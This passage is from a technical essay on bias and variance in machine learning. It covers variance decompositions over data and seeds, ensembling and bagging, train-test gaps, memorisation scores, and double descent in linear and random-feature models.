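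The split can also be seen by writing the prediction as a sum, f = m + a(D) + b(R) + c(D, R), where a(D) is the average over seeds minus m, b(R) is the average over samples minus m, and c(D, R) is the remainder. In the example, the last three terms are 2d, r and 3dr. Because c averages to zero over either seeds or samples, these three terms are uncorrelated and their variances add.

Statisticians have long used this method, which they call analysis of variance (ANOVA). Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, proposed it for neural networks at about the same time as Adlam and Pennington, and advise anyone who discusses "the effects of initialization" to say which interactions the phrase includes. In the example, the seed accounts for 71% (10/14) of the variance if the interaction is included and 7% (1/14) if it isn't.

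The two-weight predictor also has an interaction. Suppose its two possible training examples are equally likely, and u₁ and u₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction over seeds is 3 for both samples, so V_D = 0. The average prediction over samples is 3 + (u₁ + u₂)/2, so V_R = ½. The total variance is 1, which leaves V_DR = ½. Half of the total variance therefore involves the sample even though V_D = 0, because the sample determines which initial weight remains in the prediction.

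### Measuring the terms with pairs of models

Half the mean squared difference between two independently trained models equals the variance. If the two models share a sample or a seed, the pieces that depend only on what they share cancel. For two models with the same sample and different seeds,

f − f′ = b(R) − b(R′) + c(D, R) − c(D, R′)

The cross products average to zero, so half the mean square is V_R + V_DR. The same argument with a shared seed gives V_D + V_DR.

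| Pair of models | Half the mean squared difference | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same sample, new seed | V_R + V_DR | 10 |
| New sample, same seed | V_D + V_DR | 13 |
| New sample, new seed | V_D + V_R + V_DR | 14 |

Subtraction then gives each term:

V_D = 14 − 10 = 4

V_R = 14 − 13 = 1

V_DR = 10 + 13 − 14 = 9

The recipe follows from the proofs of Adlam and Pennington, who compare a predictor with a copy that shares some of its sources of randomness and redraws the others. Like the original formula, it needs independent samples but no labels. The "same seed" must also reproduce every random choice in training, including the initial weights and the order of the data.

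Four models, trained on two samples with two seeds each, give two pairs of each kind. Estimates from these pairs are right on average but can be far off in any one case. If the four models are the ones in the example, the half squared differences average 20 for pairs with the same sample and 10 for pairs that share nothing. The estimate of V_D is then 10 − 20 = −10, although the true value is 4. Averaging over many test inputs helps somewhat, but the predictions for every input still come from the same two samples and two seeds, so a reliable estimate needs more samples and more seeds.

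Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, used a much larger grid. In their experiments on learning polynomial functions, they trained 400 networks at every setting, one for each pairing of 20 training samples with 20 initialisations. They then compared the errors of predictors averaged over initialisations, samples or both. In the example, leaving out label noise, a single model has an expected error of squared bias + 14. Averaging over all initialisations reduces this to squared bias + 4, averaging over all samples reduces it to squared bias + 1, and averaging over both leaves only the squared bias. The differences between these errors give the three terms.

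This method also has a small error, because a finite average does not completely remove a source of variance. Neal and colleagues used ten seeds for each of ten samples. With ten fresh seeds per sample, the averages in the example would have a variance over samples of 4 + 10/10 = 5 instead of 4. An experimenter can estimate this excess and subtract it, or avoid it by using the pairwise recipe.

The comparison also shows that an experiment that trains many seeds on one sample and treats the squared error of their average prediction as squared bias overestimates it by V_D, on average over samples.

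### What ensembling and bagging can remove

Ensembling averages the predictions of models that share a training sample and differ in their seeds. Bagging averages over models trained on different samples. To treat both together, train one model for every combination of k_D independent samples and k_R seeds, and average all k_D × k_R predictions. The piece a(D) then becomes an average of k_D independent values, b(R) an average of k_R independent values, and c(D, R) an average of k_D × k_R uncorrelated values. As Adlam and Pennington showed, the variance is

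V_D/k_D + V_R/k_R + V_DR/(k_D k_R)

and the bias does not change.

Ensembling alone (k_D = 1) can therefore remove V_R and V_DR but never V_D. In the example, it can reduce the variance from 14 to 4. Bagging alone with one shared seed (k_R = 1) can remove V_D and V_DR, which reduces the variance to 1. Either method removes the interaction, which needs variation in both sources. In random-feature models, the interaction is the part that diverges, so either kind of averaging suppresses the peak.

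The benefit of adding more models shrinks quickly. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that two models bring 50% of the possible benefit, ten bring 90% and a hundred bring 99%. The paper is about averaging over synthetic datasets, but the rule also holds here because the fraction is 1 − 1/k for any average of this kind over k models. In the example, ten seeds on one sample remove 9 of the 10 units of variance that ensembling can remove, which leaves a variance of 5.

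Suppose now that there is enough computing power for a fixed number of models, K = k_D × k_R. The interaction term is V_DR/K however the grid is arranged, so only the other two terms matter. Substituting k_R = K/k_D gives V_D/k_D + V_R k_D/K. Setting the derivative with respect to k_D to zero gives k_D² = K V_D/V_R, and hence

k_D/k_R = V_D/V_R

The best grid in the example has four times as many samples as seeds. For K = 100:

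| Samples | Seeds | Data term | Seed term | Interaction term | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

This optimum applies only to full grids, in which every sample is paired with the same few seeds. An experimenter can instead use a new seed for every model. Training 100 models on 100 samples, each with its own seed, gives a variance of 14/100 = 0.14, well below that of the best grid. If only 20 samples are available, training five models on each, all with different seeds, gives 4/20 + 10/100 = 0.30, which is still lower than the grid's 0.49. The ratio is more useful for identifying which source of variance limits an average than for deciding how to construct one.

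Independent samples are the harder requirement to meet. Bagging usually draws resamples from one dataset, so the dataset itself never varies. The random choice of a resample is in effect part of the seed, and averaging over resamples works like ensembling. Even averaging over infinitely many resamples doesn't remove the variance that comes from having drawn this particular dataset. Each resample also contains fewer distinct examples than the full dataset, so the bias can change. *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging* (2026) accordingly describes the claim that bagging reduces variance without inflating bias as a heuristic. An alternative is to split the dataset into separate parts and train one model on each. The parts are independent, but the bias and variance are those of the smaller sample size.

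The compute used to average several models could instead train one larger model. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) compared the two options at equal compute in a solvable model with unlimited data. The variance that ensembling reduces fell just as fast when the model was enlarged instead, and enlarging it could also lower the bias, which ensembling cannot do. The paper concluded that the larger model does better whenever bias and variance both fall with size. This condition does not always hold. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) found sample sizes at which averaging two models beat one model with twice as many features, because doubling the features moved the single model closer to its peak in test error.

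### Separating the inputs from the label noise

The training sample has two random parts, the inputs X and the noise ε in their labels. Treating these and the seed as three separate sources gives seven variance terms: one for each source, one for each pair, and one for all three together. The data variance becomes V_D = V_X + V_ε + V_Xε, and the interaction between the data and the seed splits in the same way.

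With three sources of variance, there are six possible orders of averaging. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged first over label noise, then over initialisations, then over inputs, and concluded that noise and initialisation cause the peak in test error. Lin and Dobriban showed that in every order, the first source receives all the interactions it takes part in, the second receives its interaction with the third, and the third receives only its own term.

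They then compared orders of decomposition in a two-layer linear network with a fixed random first layer. With fewer than two input dimensions per training example, the initialisation dominated the variance in the order that d'Ascoli and colleagues had used, but swapping the last two sources made the inputs dominate. The whole discrepancy came from the interaction between inputs and initialisation, which was the largest term.

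In these models, label noise alone contributed no variance (V_ε was zero), and neither did its interaction with the seed alone. The predictions are linear in the labels, so an error in one label shifts the predictions in a direction that depends on that label's input, and averaging over all possible inputs cancels the shift. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) reports the same for ordinary linear regression, where noise contributes to the variance only through its interaction with the inputs. Noise can still add a lot of variance this way, because the interaction terms grow in proportion to the noise variance.

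The three-way split also shows which part of the variance due to noise an ensemble can remove. Averaging over seeds removes the part that involves the noise, the inputs and the seed together, but leaves V_Xε in full, because every member of the ensemble is trained on the same wrong labels. d'Ascoli and colleagues found this pattern in their equations for an ensemble of K models, where one part of the noise variance falls as 1/K and the rest remains however large K becomes.

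Some studies define the mean predictor by averaging only over the label noise, with the inputs and the seed held fixed. Adlam and Pennington showed that the "bias" in these studies equals the squared bias of the fully averaged predictor plus V_X, V_R and the interaction between inputs and seed. This sum can rise and even diverge as a network gets wider, while the bias of the fully averaged predictor falls.

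## What a gap between training and test error does and does not show

Measuring variance requires at least two trained models, but measuring the gap between training and test error requires only one, which is probably why people so often treat the gap as the sign of overfitting. Two exact formulas for the gap both depend on how strongly a training example affects the model's error on that same example, whereas variance depends on how the whole sample affects predictions at new inputs. Either the gap or the variance can therefore be large while the other is small.

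### How a label affects its own prediction

In a fixed design, the test uses fresh labels at the training inputs. Take one such input. Let y be its label in the training sample, y* a fresh label and f the model's prediction there. Then

E[(y* − f)²] − E[(y − f)²] = 2 E[y f] − 2 E[y* f] = 2 Cov(y, f)

The squared labels cancel in expectation because y and y* have the same distribution. The fresh label y* is independent of f, so E[y* f] equals E[y] E[f], which leaves twice the covariance between y and f. Averaging over the training inputs gives the formula quoted earlier from Rosset and Tibshirani, in which the expected gap is twice the average covariance between a label and its fitted value.

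Statisticians call this gap the "optimism" of the training error. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, derived a formula of this kind for yes-or-no labels. His example was a football kicker's 100 field-goal attempts. A two-parameter model that predicted success from distance got 31 kicks wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.31 was too low by only 0.012. When he fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong. The estimated optimism rose to 0.066 because, with fewer labels, each one had more effect on its own prediction.

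Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) note in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the formula for squared error needs no assumptions about the predictor. For least squares with p parameters, n examples and noise variance σ², the covariances add up to pσ², so the gap is 2σ²p/n. Suppose the true relation is linear, so there is no bias, and p = 20, n = 100 and σ² = 1. The variance is then σ²p/n = 0.2, the training error is 0.8, and the error on fresh labels is 1.2, a gap of 0.4.

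Only half of this gap reflects worse predictions on fresh labels. A predictor equal to the true relation would have an error of 1 on both the training labels and the fresh ones. Least squares has an error of 1.2 on fresh labels, and the extra 0.2 is its variance. The other half of the gap is a drop in training error from 1 to 0.8, which occurs because the fitted model follows the noise in its own labels. This drop does not affect anyone who uses the model.

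The gap is larger when the test inputs are new than when they are the same as the training inputs. For normally distributed inputs, Patil and colleagues give it as σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1)), where the second term is the variance.

| Parameters | Training error | Error at same inputs | Gap | Error at new inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 11 | 10.9 |

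With 20 parameters, the fixed-design formula approximates the gap at new inputs fairly well. With 90 parameters, it leaves out most of the gap, because the variance at new inputs is 10.

The variance isn't always half the fixed-design gap either. For the halved sample mean in the earlier shrinkage example, it was a quarter of the gap.

### Swapping one example out of the sample

The other formula comes from stability theory, the study of how much a learning algorithm's output changes when its training sample changes slightly. The formula applies to any loss and to new inputs.

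Write L(z; D) for the loss on example z of the model trained on sample D. Let zᵢ be one of the n examples in D, and let Dᵢ be the same sample with zᵢ swapped for a fresh example. The average of L(zᵢ; D) over i is the training error. The model trained on Dᵢ has never seen zᵢ, and Dᵢ is as good a random sample as D, so the expected value of L(zᵢ; Dᵢ) is the expected test error. Hence

expected gap = average over i of E[L(zᵢ; Dᵢ) − L(zᵢ; D)]

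The expected gap is the average increase in loss on a training example when another example replaces it in the sample. If the prediction is the mean of four labels, each with variance 4, the expected squared loss on a label is 3 while it is in the sample and 5 after it is replaced, so the gap is 2, as before.

Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write out an equivalent identity and use it to approximate the gap for networks that have nearly finished training. In their approximation, the gap depends on how far a swap moves the network's weights and how sharply the loss curves in those directions. A swap that moves the weights far in directions that barely affect the loss contributes little to the gap.

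The identity also guarantees that if no swap can change any loss by more than some amount, the expected gap can't exceed that amount. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) trace this line of work back to a 1978 paper by Rogers and Wagner, and credit Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) with uniform stability, a strong condition that is enough to guarantee learning. They emphasise that stability is a property of the learning rule, not of the class of predictors it chooses from. For example, the class for nearest-neighbour prediction has unbounded complexity, so bounds based on the class cannot work, but Rogers and Wagner still bounded its error through stability.

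This supports the earlier objection to Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat that a large model class doesn't imply high variance. But the guarantee is about the gap between training and test error. Variance measures how much predictions differ across training samples that may have no examples in common, whereas a swap changes only one example.

### Memorisation scores

The identity averages over examples, but the term for each example is also informative. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated a closely related quantity for every training image in three datasets. This quantity, the memorisation score, is the probability that a network classifies the image correctly after training on the full sample, minus the probability when that image is left out. A score near 0 means that the other images are enough to predict the label, or that the network misclassifies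 the image either way. A score near 1 means that the network classifies the image correctly only if it was trained on that image.

Leaving out each image in turn would have taken millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, with 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. Both groups trained on the same number of images, so the estimate in effect swaps the image for another, whereas the definition leaves it out. The average score is therefore the gap between training and test error for networks trained on 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100 these networks classified 72.3% of test images correctly, so if they fitted nearly all of their training images, the average score must be about 0.28.

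The scores were very uneven. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or higher. The high-scoring images looked like a mix of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely unusual ones. Removing this 32% from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. So the images that contributed most to the gap were more useful than average.

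Feldman and Zhang explain this by the many rare kinds of image within each class. A network can't classify a rare kind correctly without training on an example of it, and it can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both. To test this, they searched CIFAR-100 for pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image, and found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost in overall accuracy.

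Some of this benefit is an artefact of the datasets. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. But more than 80% of the influences found were weaker, mostly between similar-looking images from different sources. I expect a dataset without duplicates to show a smaller effect of the same kind.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. With this method, 38 images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The other layers had already learned from the images left out of each subset. Measuring variance by retraining only part of a network can therefore miss most of the network's dependence on its training sample.

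### When the training error is zero

If a model fits its sample exactly, the training error is zero and the gap is the whole test error. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, point out that the usual split into training error and gap then amounts to "TestError = 0 + TestError". Under squared loss, the expected gap of an interpolating model is

gap = noise + squared bias + variance

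The noise would be there for the best possible predictor too, and the bias may have nothing to do with the particular sample.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes three outcomes of interpolation. Interpolation is "benign" if predictions are right almost everywhere, "tempered" if they are roughly right but fitting the noise clearly hurts, and "catastrophic" if they are wrong almost everywhere. The training error is zero in all three, so the gap differs between them only because the test error differs.

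The gap between training and test error can be misleading because two models with the same gap can differ in avoidable error. Patil and colleagues measure a model's complexity by the number of parameters least squares would need to have the same gap at new inputs. Consider an ideal interpolator whose predictions at new inputs are exactly right, which some of the solvable models in the next section approach. If the noise variance is 1, its test error is 1, the lowest possible. Its training error is 0, so its gap is also 1. With 100 examples, least squares has the same gap at about 38 parameters, where its training error is 0.62 and its test error is 1.62. That test error is 0.62 higher than it needs to be.

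Patil and colleagues also propose a version that trains and tests the model on pure-noise labels. This removes bias from the gap but not noise. With 100 examples, no interpolator can score below about 38 on either version.

A model can depend heavily on a training label at one input and very little on it everywhere else. Curth gives the example of random forests, which average many decision trees. When they interpolate, they return the stored label at a training input, as a single nearest neighbour would, but at a new input they can average over several neighbours. Returning stored labels determines the training error, while the averaging determines the variance at new inputs. Measuring that variance shows how much of an interpolator's gap between training and test error comes from its particular sample and seed.

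### Five predictors with the same test error

The five artificial predictors below make the difference between the gap and the variance easier to see. Suppose that the true mean label is 3 at every input and that no input occurs twice. Each predictor has a test error of 2, of which 1 is noise.

| Predictor | Training error | Gap | Squared bias | Data variance | Seed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
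| Always predicts 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts 2 or 4 everywhere, by a coin toss before training | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicts the latest label seen, with each example scored before use | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the stored label at training inputs and 2 elsewhere | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the label of the nearest training input | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The constant predictor ignores its training sample, so it has no variance and no gap between training and test error. The coin-toss predictor has variance but also no gap, because the coin doesn't depend on the training examples or the new ones. Averaging its predictions over seeds would remove this variance.

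The third predictor learns in a single pass. Each example is new to the model when it predicts the label, so the loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of the test error at that moment. The gap is therefore zero whatever the variance is. Real one-pass training can show a small gap because the model improves during the pass, while the average training loss includes its early errors.

The gap is still tiny if we wait until training is finished and score the predictor on its whole sample of 100 examples. It has no error on the last example and an expected error of 2 on each of the other 99, which gives a training error of 1.98 and a gap of 0.02. The gap is this small because 99 of the 100 labels have no effect on their own predictions, but the variance is 1 because every prediction depends on the last label.

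The fourth predictor, a biased interpolator, has as large a gap as the nearest-neighbour predictor, but two copies of it trained on different samples agree at every new input. Changing its default from 2 to 3 would halve its test error, while collecting more data or averaging over samples would not reduce it.

A less artificial case is nearest-neighbour prediction without label noise, which has zero training error but still makes errors on new inputs. Curth attributes this gap entirely to bias, although some of it counts as variance under the definitions used here.

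### Comparing reused data with fresh data

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a different way to measure how much learning from a finite sample worsens a model's performance. They compare a network that goes through its sample many times, which they call the "Real World", with an identical network that trains for the same number of steps but gets new examples at every step, which they call the "Ideal World". The "bootstrap error" is the difference between the two networks' test errors, and it doesn't depend on the training error.

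This comparison needs far more data than most benchmarks have, so Nakkiran and colleagues made CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. An image generator produced the images, and a classifier labeled them. In the main experiment, the ordinary networks made 100 passes through 50,000 images, while their counterparts made one pass through 5 million. Both networks stopped training if the ordinary network's training error fell to 1%, because after that the ordinary network would hardly change while its counterpart kept improving. The researchers measured soft error, which is the probability a network assigns to the wrong classes.

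For several standard architectures, soft error on test images was similar whether the networks trained repeatedly on the same images or only on new ones. These included some architectures with large gaps between training and test error. Among 500 randomly generated architectures with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the soft errors under the two kinds of training were often within 3% of each other. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent every function the convolutional network could. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network had lower test error. It had a similar advantage when every example was new, so the advantage can't depend on how the networks respond to repeated images.

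These results are good evidence that a large gap can exist when reusing the data has done little harm, but they don't extend to every setting. The bootstrap error was larger for small samples and for training without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images). It was also large in a linear regression with 1,000 input dimensions and 20 examples. The comparison also depends on the loss. For one of the image classifiers, the soft errors stayed close while the cross-entropy losses diverged drastically, because repeated training had made the ordinary network much more confident, including where it was wrong.

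A small bootstrap error doesn't imply a small variance. The network trained on fresh data also depends on its seed and on the examples it received, and two networks can have equal test errors while making different predictions. The latest-label predictor is an extreme case. Its final prediction is a single noisy label whether or not its examples repeat, so its bootstrap error is zero, but variance makes up half of its test error.

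### When a gap reflects overfitting

A gap reflects overfitting if the model would have had a lower test error by following its training sample less closely. The direct way to check is to make the model follow the sample less closely, for example by stopping training earlier or penalizing large weights, and see whether the test error falls. By this check, the nearest-neighbour predictor in the table above overfits, because averaging the ten nearest labels raises its training error from 0 to 0.9 and lowers its test error from 2 to 1.1. The biased interpolator does not overfit, because deleting its stored labels raises its training error to 2 and leaves its test error unchanged.

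A comparison used to identify overfitting should vary only how closely the algorithm fits its sample. But Neal's definition of overfitting allows a comparison with any other predictor, such as one that always returns 3. That predictor has an error of 1 on both training and test examples, so the biased interpolator counts as overfitted, even though its stored labels don't increase its error at new inputs.

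Variance helps identify the cause of the gap. If overfitting comes from accidents of the particular sample, models trained on other samples should make different errors at new inputs. An experimenter can measure the relevant variance, which is the data variance plus the interaction variance, by changing the sample and keeping the seed fixed. If this variance is small compared with the test error above the noise, most of that error is common to all samples, and a large gap is weak evidence of overfitting. If it is large, reducing it can lower the test error, but is not guaranteed to. For example, the sample mean multiplied by 0.5 had both a gap and some variance, but shrinking it further would have increased its test error.

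Variance may not reveal the harm when overfitting makes networks overconfident. If every network becomes too confident after many passes through its data, fitting the sample closely has done harm, but the part of this harm that all the networks share counts as bias. Comparing the test loss with the test loss at an earlier stopping point would reveal it. I would therefore use this comparison to judge whether overfitting has occurred, and treat the variance as evidence about its source.

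A more general objection is that bias also depends on the sample size. The mean predictor averages over samples of a fixed size n, so it changes with n. For example, an algorithm might add up its n labels and divide by n + 90, again with a true mean of 3 and noise of 1.

| Sample size | Squared bias | Variance | Fixed-design gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.29 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

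With 10 examples, the variance and the gap are both close to zero, but almost all of the avoidable error would disappear with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues observed something related in their image classifiers, where a larger sample mainly allowed the ordinary network to train for longer before it had fitted the sample and stopped improving. The bootstrap error leaves out this benefit because it compares the two networks after the same number of steps.

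Rare kinds of image can also cause error that counts as bias but comes from having too small a sample. Suppose one training sample in ten includes an example of some rare kind, and a network classifies that kind correctly only if it has seen an example. If a correct answer is coded as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the mean prediction is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.9² = 0.81, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nine tenths of the error counts as bias, although every network would get these images right if its sample were large enough to include an example. Retraining on new samples of the same size would mostly produce networks that agree on the wrong answer, so an experimenter also has to vary the sample size to detect this kind of error.

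## Models in which bias and variance can be calculated exactly

In a few simple models, bias and variance have exact formulas, so researchers can calculate how they change with model size without retraining the models. The formulas are directly relevant to the claim by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat that low bias brings high variance. In these models, variance does rise as the model grows, but only up to a point, and in some of them none of the variance comes from the training sample.

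### Linear regression with more parameters than examples

Neal and colleagues begin with least squares regression in a fixed design. There are n training inputs and p parameters, one for each input coordinate. The true relation is linear, and the label noise has variance σ². If p is at most n and the inputs vary in every direction, the variance averaged over the training inputs is the familiar σ²p/n. If p exceeds n, it is σ²r/n, where r is the rank of the data, the number of independent directions the training inputs span. The rank cannot exceed n, so the variance stays at or below σ² as p grows.

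When r = n, the model interpolates the training data. Every interpolator has a variance of σ² at its training inputs, so this limit doesn't indicate how much the model's predictions vary at new inputs.

When there are more parameters than examples, the predictions also depend on the initial weights, as they did for the two-weight predictor. If the initial weights are independent with variance 1/p, they add |x⊥|²/p to the variance at x, where x⊥ is the part of x orthogonal to all the training inputs. This term is zero at the training inputs.

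Neal and colleagues also prove that the variance from initialisation shrinks in large nonlinear networks, on the strong assumption that training changes the weights only in a small, fixed set of directions. Their bound is proportional to L²/p, where L measures how sharply a prediction can change with the weights, so it shrinks only if L² grows more slowly than p. In linear regression, L is the length of the input. If every new parameter brings a new input coordinate with variance 1, the average squared length is p, and the initialisation term at new inputs is 1 − n/p, which rises with p. Whether this variance disappears in large linear models therefore depends on how the inputs and initial weights are scaled.

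### Double descent

At new inputs, however, the variance from label noise is σ²p/(n − p − 1) if the inputs are normally distributed, as in the earlier formula from Patil and colleagues. With 100 examples, it becomes infinite at 99 parameters. Beyond n + 1 parameters, many weight settings fit the sample exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The variance from label noise is then σ²n/(p − n − 1), which falls as p grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the limit for large samples as σ²/(γ − 1), where γ = p/n.

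The result is double descent, in which the test error first follows the classical U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows, then peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit its sample, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named the pattern in 2019, though Lin and Dobriban point to related work going back to 1989. The peak occurs because at the threshold there are as many equations as unknowns and only one solution. Some combinations of weights barely affect the training predictions, so fitting a little noise takes huge weights. With more parameters, small weights can fit the same noise.

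Adding parameters also makes the model miss more of the signal. A sample of n inputs spans only n of the p directions, and the smallest-weight solution has no component in the others. If the true mean labels have variance s², this loses s²(1 − n/p) of the signal on average. The loss is all bias when the training inputs are fixed, but part of it becomes variance when they vary, because different samples span different directions. Projecting a weight vector onto n random directions out of p gives, on average, n/p times that vector, so the mean predictor is n/p times the true relation. The squared bias is therefore s²(1 − n/p)², and the remaining s²(n/p)(1 − n/p) is variance from the inputs.

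The table uses n = 100, s² = 4 and σ² = 1.

| Parameters | Squared bias | Variance from inputs | Variance from label noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 11.11 | 11.47 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

Almost all of the error at the peak is variance from label noise. The second descent ends at about 200 parameters, after which bias dominates and the error rises towards 4, the error of a model that always predicts zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading double descent as a law that larger models always generalise better.

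However, comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of model size. Adlam and Pennington object that a linear model has one parameter per input coordinate, so enlarging the model also changes the data. They therefore studied a model whose size can be chosen independently of the data.

### Random features and the source of the peak

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights W are random and never trained. The hidden units turn an input x into features by applying a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh, to each entry of Wx. Only the output weights are trained, by ridge regression. The width p no longer depends on the input dimension d, and W serves as the seed.

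Adlam and Pennington assumed normally distributed inputs, a linear true relation and noisy labels, and let n, d and p go to infinity at fixed ratios. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the squared bias never rises with width, and the data variance V_D and the seed variance V_R stay finite at every width. The interaction variance V_DR diverges as p approaches n. Even without label noise, it diverges because of the interaction between the training inputs and the seed. Label noise adds a second diverging term, which makes the peak worse.

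A case with one training example, one random feature and no noise shows how this can happen. The true label is the sum of the two input coordinates, so the training input (1, 0) has label 1. The feature is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the model multiplies it by a single trained weight.

Suppose w = (0.01, 1). The feature is 0.01 at the training input, so the trained weight must be 100. At the new input (0, 1), the feature is 1, so the model predicts 100, but the true label is 1. With w = (−0.01, 1), the model predicts −100.

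The error is huge because the training input and the feature happen to be nearly perpendicular, though neither is unusual on its own. If both are normally distributed, the variance grows without limit as the ridge penalty goes to zero. But for this training input, large positive and large negative predictions are equally likely, and their average over w is 0, which is also the prediction of the smallest-weight solution on the raw inputs. If w is fixed instead, the average over training inputs is the best prediction that this feature allows. Averaging over either the training input or the feature gives a finite result, so V_D and V_R are finite and only V_DR diverges.

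d'Ascoli and colleagues, who blamed the peak on label noise and initialisation, used nearly the same model. Their total bias and variance agree with those of Adlam and Pennington, who showed that the "initialisation variance" in that paper is V_R plus the interaction between inputs and seed. In the toy model, that label would blame the seed for an error that a different training input would have prevented just as well.

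D'Ascoli and colleagues also show that, with a vanishing penalty, the bias and the variance from sampling the inputs stay constant after the peak, once p exceeds n. Extra features then don't let the model express anything new on its sample, and help only by averaging out the randomness of the existing ones. The initialisation variance falls to zero in proportion to 1/p, while some variance from label noise remains however wide the model is. A single very wide model therefore has the same test error as an infinite ensemble of narrower ones, provided these are also past the threshold.

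The bias formula of Adlam and Pennington has the same flat stretch. If the features are linear, it simplifies to

squared bias = (1 − k/d)², where k is the smaller of n and p

as a fraction of the signal, for k up to d. The formula treats examples and hidden units alike. Each kind limits the number of directions the model can learn, and adding more of the plentiful kind does not reduce the bias.

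### Why some studies report a diverging bias

Hastie et al. and Mei and Montanari averaged over the label noise alone, as in the definition mentioned earlier. Mei and Montanari found that the resulting "bias" of random-feature models diverges at the threshold. The toy model has no label noise, so under this definition the mean predictor is the trained predictor itself, and its entire error counts as bias. Adlam and Pennington find such a bias hard to reconcile with the usual reading of bias as a measure of a model's wrong assumptions, since a wider model should make fewer of them.

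Yang and colleagues write early in their paper that fixed design tends to have the larger bias and the smaller variance, but later they write the opposite. The first statement is correct, by the law of total variance. The variance over whole samples is the average fixed-design variance plus the variance, over training inputs, of the fixed-design mean prediction. The second term cannot be negative, so the fixed-design variance is, on average, no larger than the variance over whole samples. The total error is the same either way, so the fixed-design bias is, on average, no smaller. At 200 parameters in the table above, fixing the inputs gives a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 1.01, while averaging over them gives 1 and 2.01.

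### A variance that owes nothing to the sample

Yang and colleagues proved a theorem about a two-layer linear network, with prediction a·(Wx), where W is a random first layer with p rows and ridge regression trains only a. The labels have no noise. The input dimension d goes to infinity, with p/d approaching a constant γ (here the ratio of width to input dimension) and n/d going to infinity. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, and for γ up to 1, the theorem gives, as fractions of the signal,

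squared bias = (1 − γ)²

variance = γ(1 − γ)

total = 1 − γ

The variance rises until the width is half the input dimension, then falls to zero at γ = 1. The test error falls throughout.

The paper presents this as theoretical support for its main experimental finding, that variance first rises and then falls with width. But the limit n/d → ∞ means that the data are unlimited, which changes what the variance measures. The trained output weights are

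a = (WXXᵀWᵀ + λI)⁻¹ W X y

where the columns of X are the training inputs, y = Xᵀθ is the list of labels and θ is the true weight vector. The sample enters only through XXᵀ. With unlimited data, XXᵀ settles down to a multiple of the identity matrix, (n/d)I in the paper's scaling, whichever sample the algorithm receives. The theorem scales the penalty as λ = (n/d)λ₀, so the factors of n/d cancel, leaving

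a = (WWᵀ + λ₀I)⁻¹ W θ

Two networks with the same first layer make the same predictions even if they share no training examples, so V_D and V_DR are both zero and V_R is the entire variance.

The formulas follow from the argument about random directions. As λ₀ goes to zero, the network's effective weight vector Wᵀa becomes the projection of θ onto the p directions that the rows of W span. These are a random fraction γ of all d directions, so the projection captures a fraction γ of the signal and the error is 1 − γ. The average projection over all W is γθ, so the squared bias is (1 − γ)². Subtracting this from the error gives the variance, γ(1 − γ).

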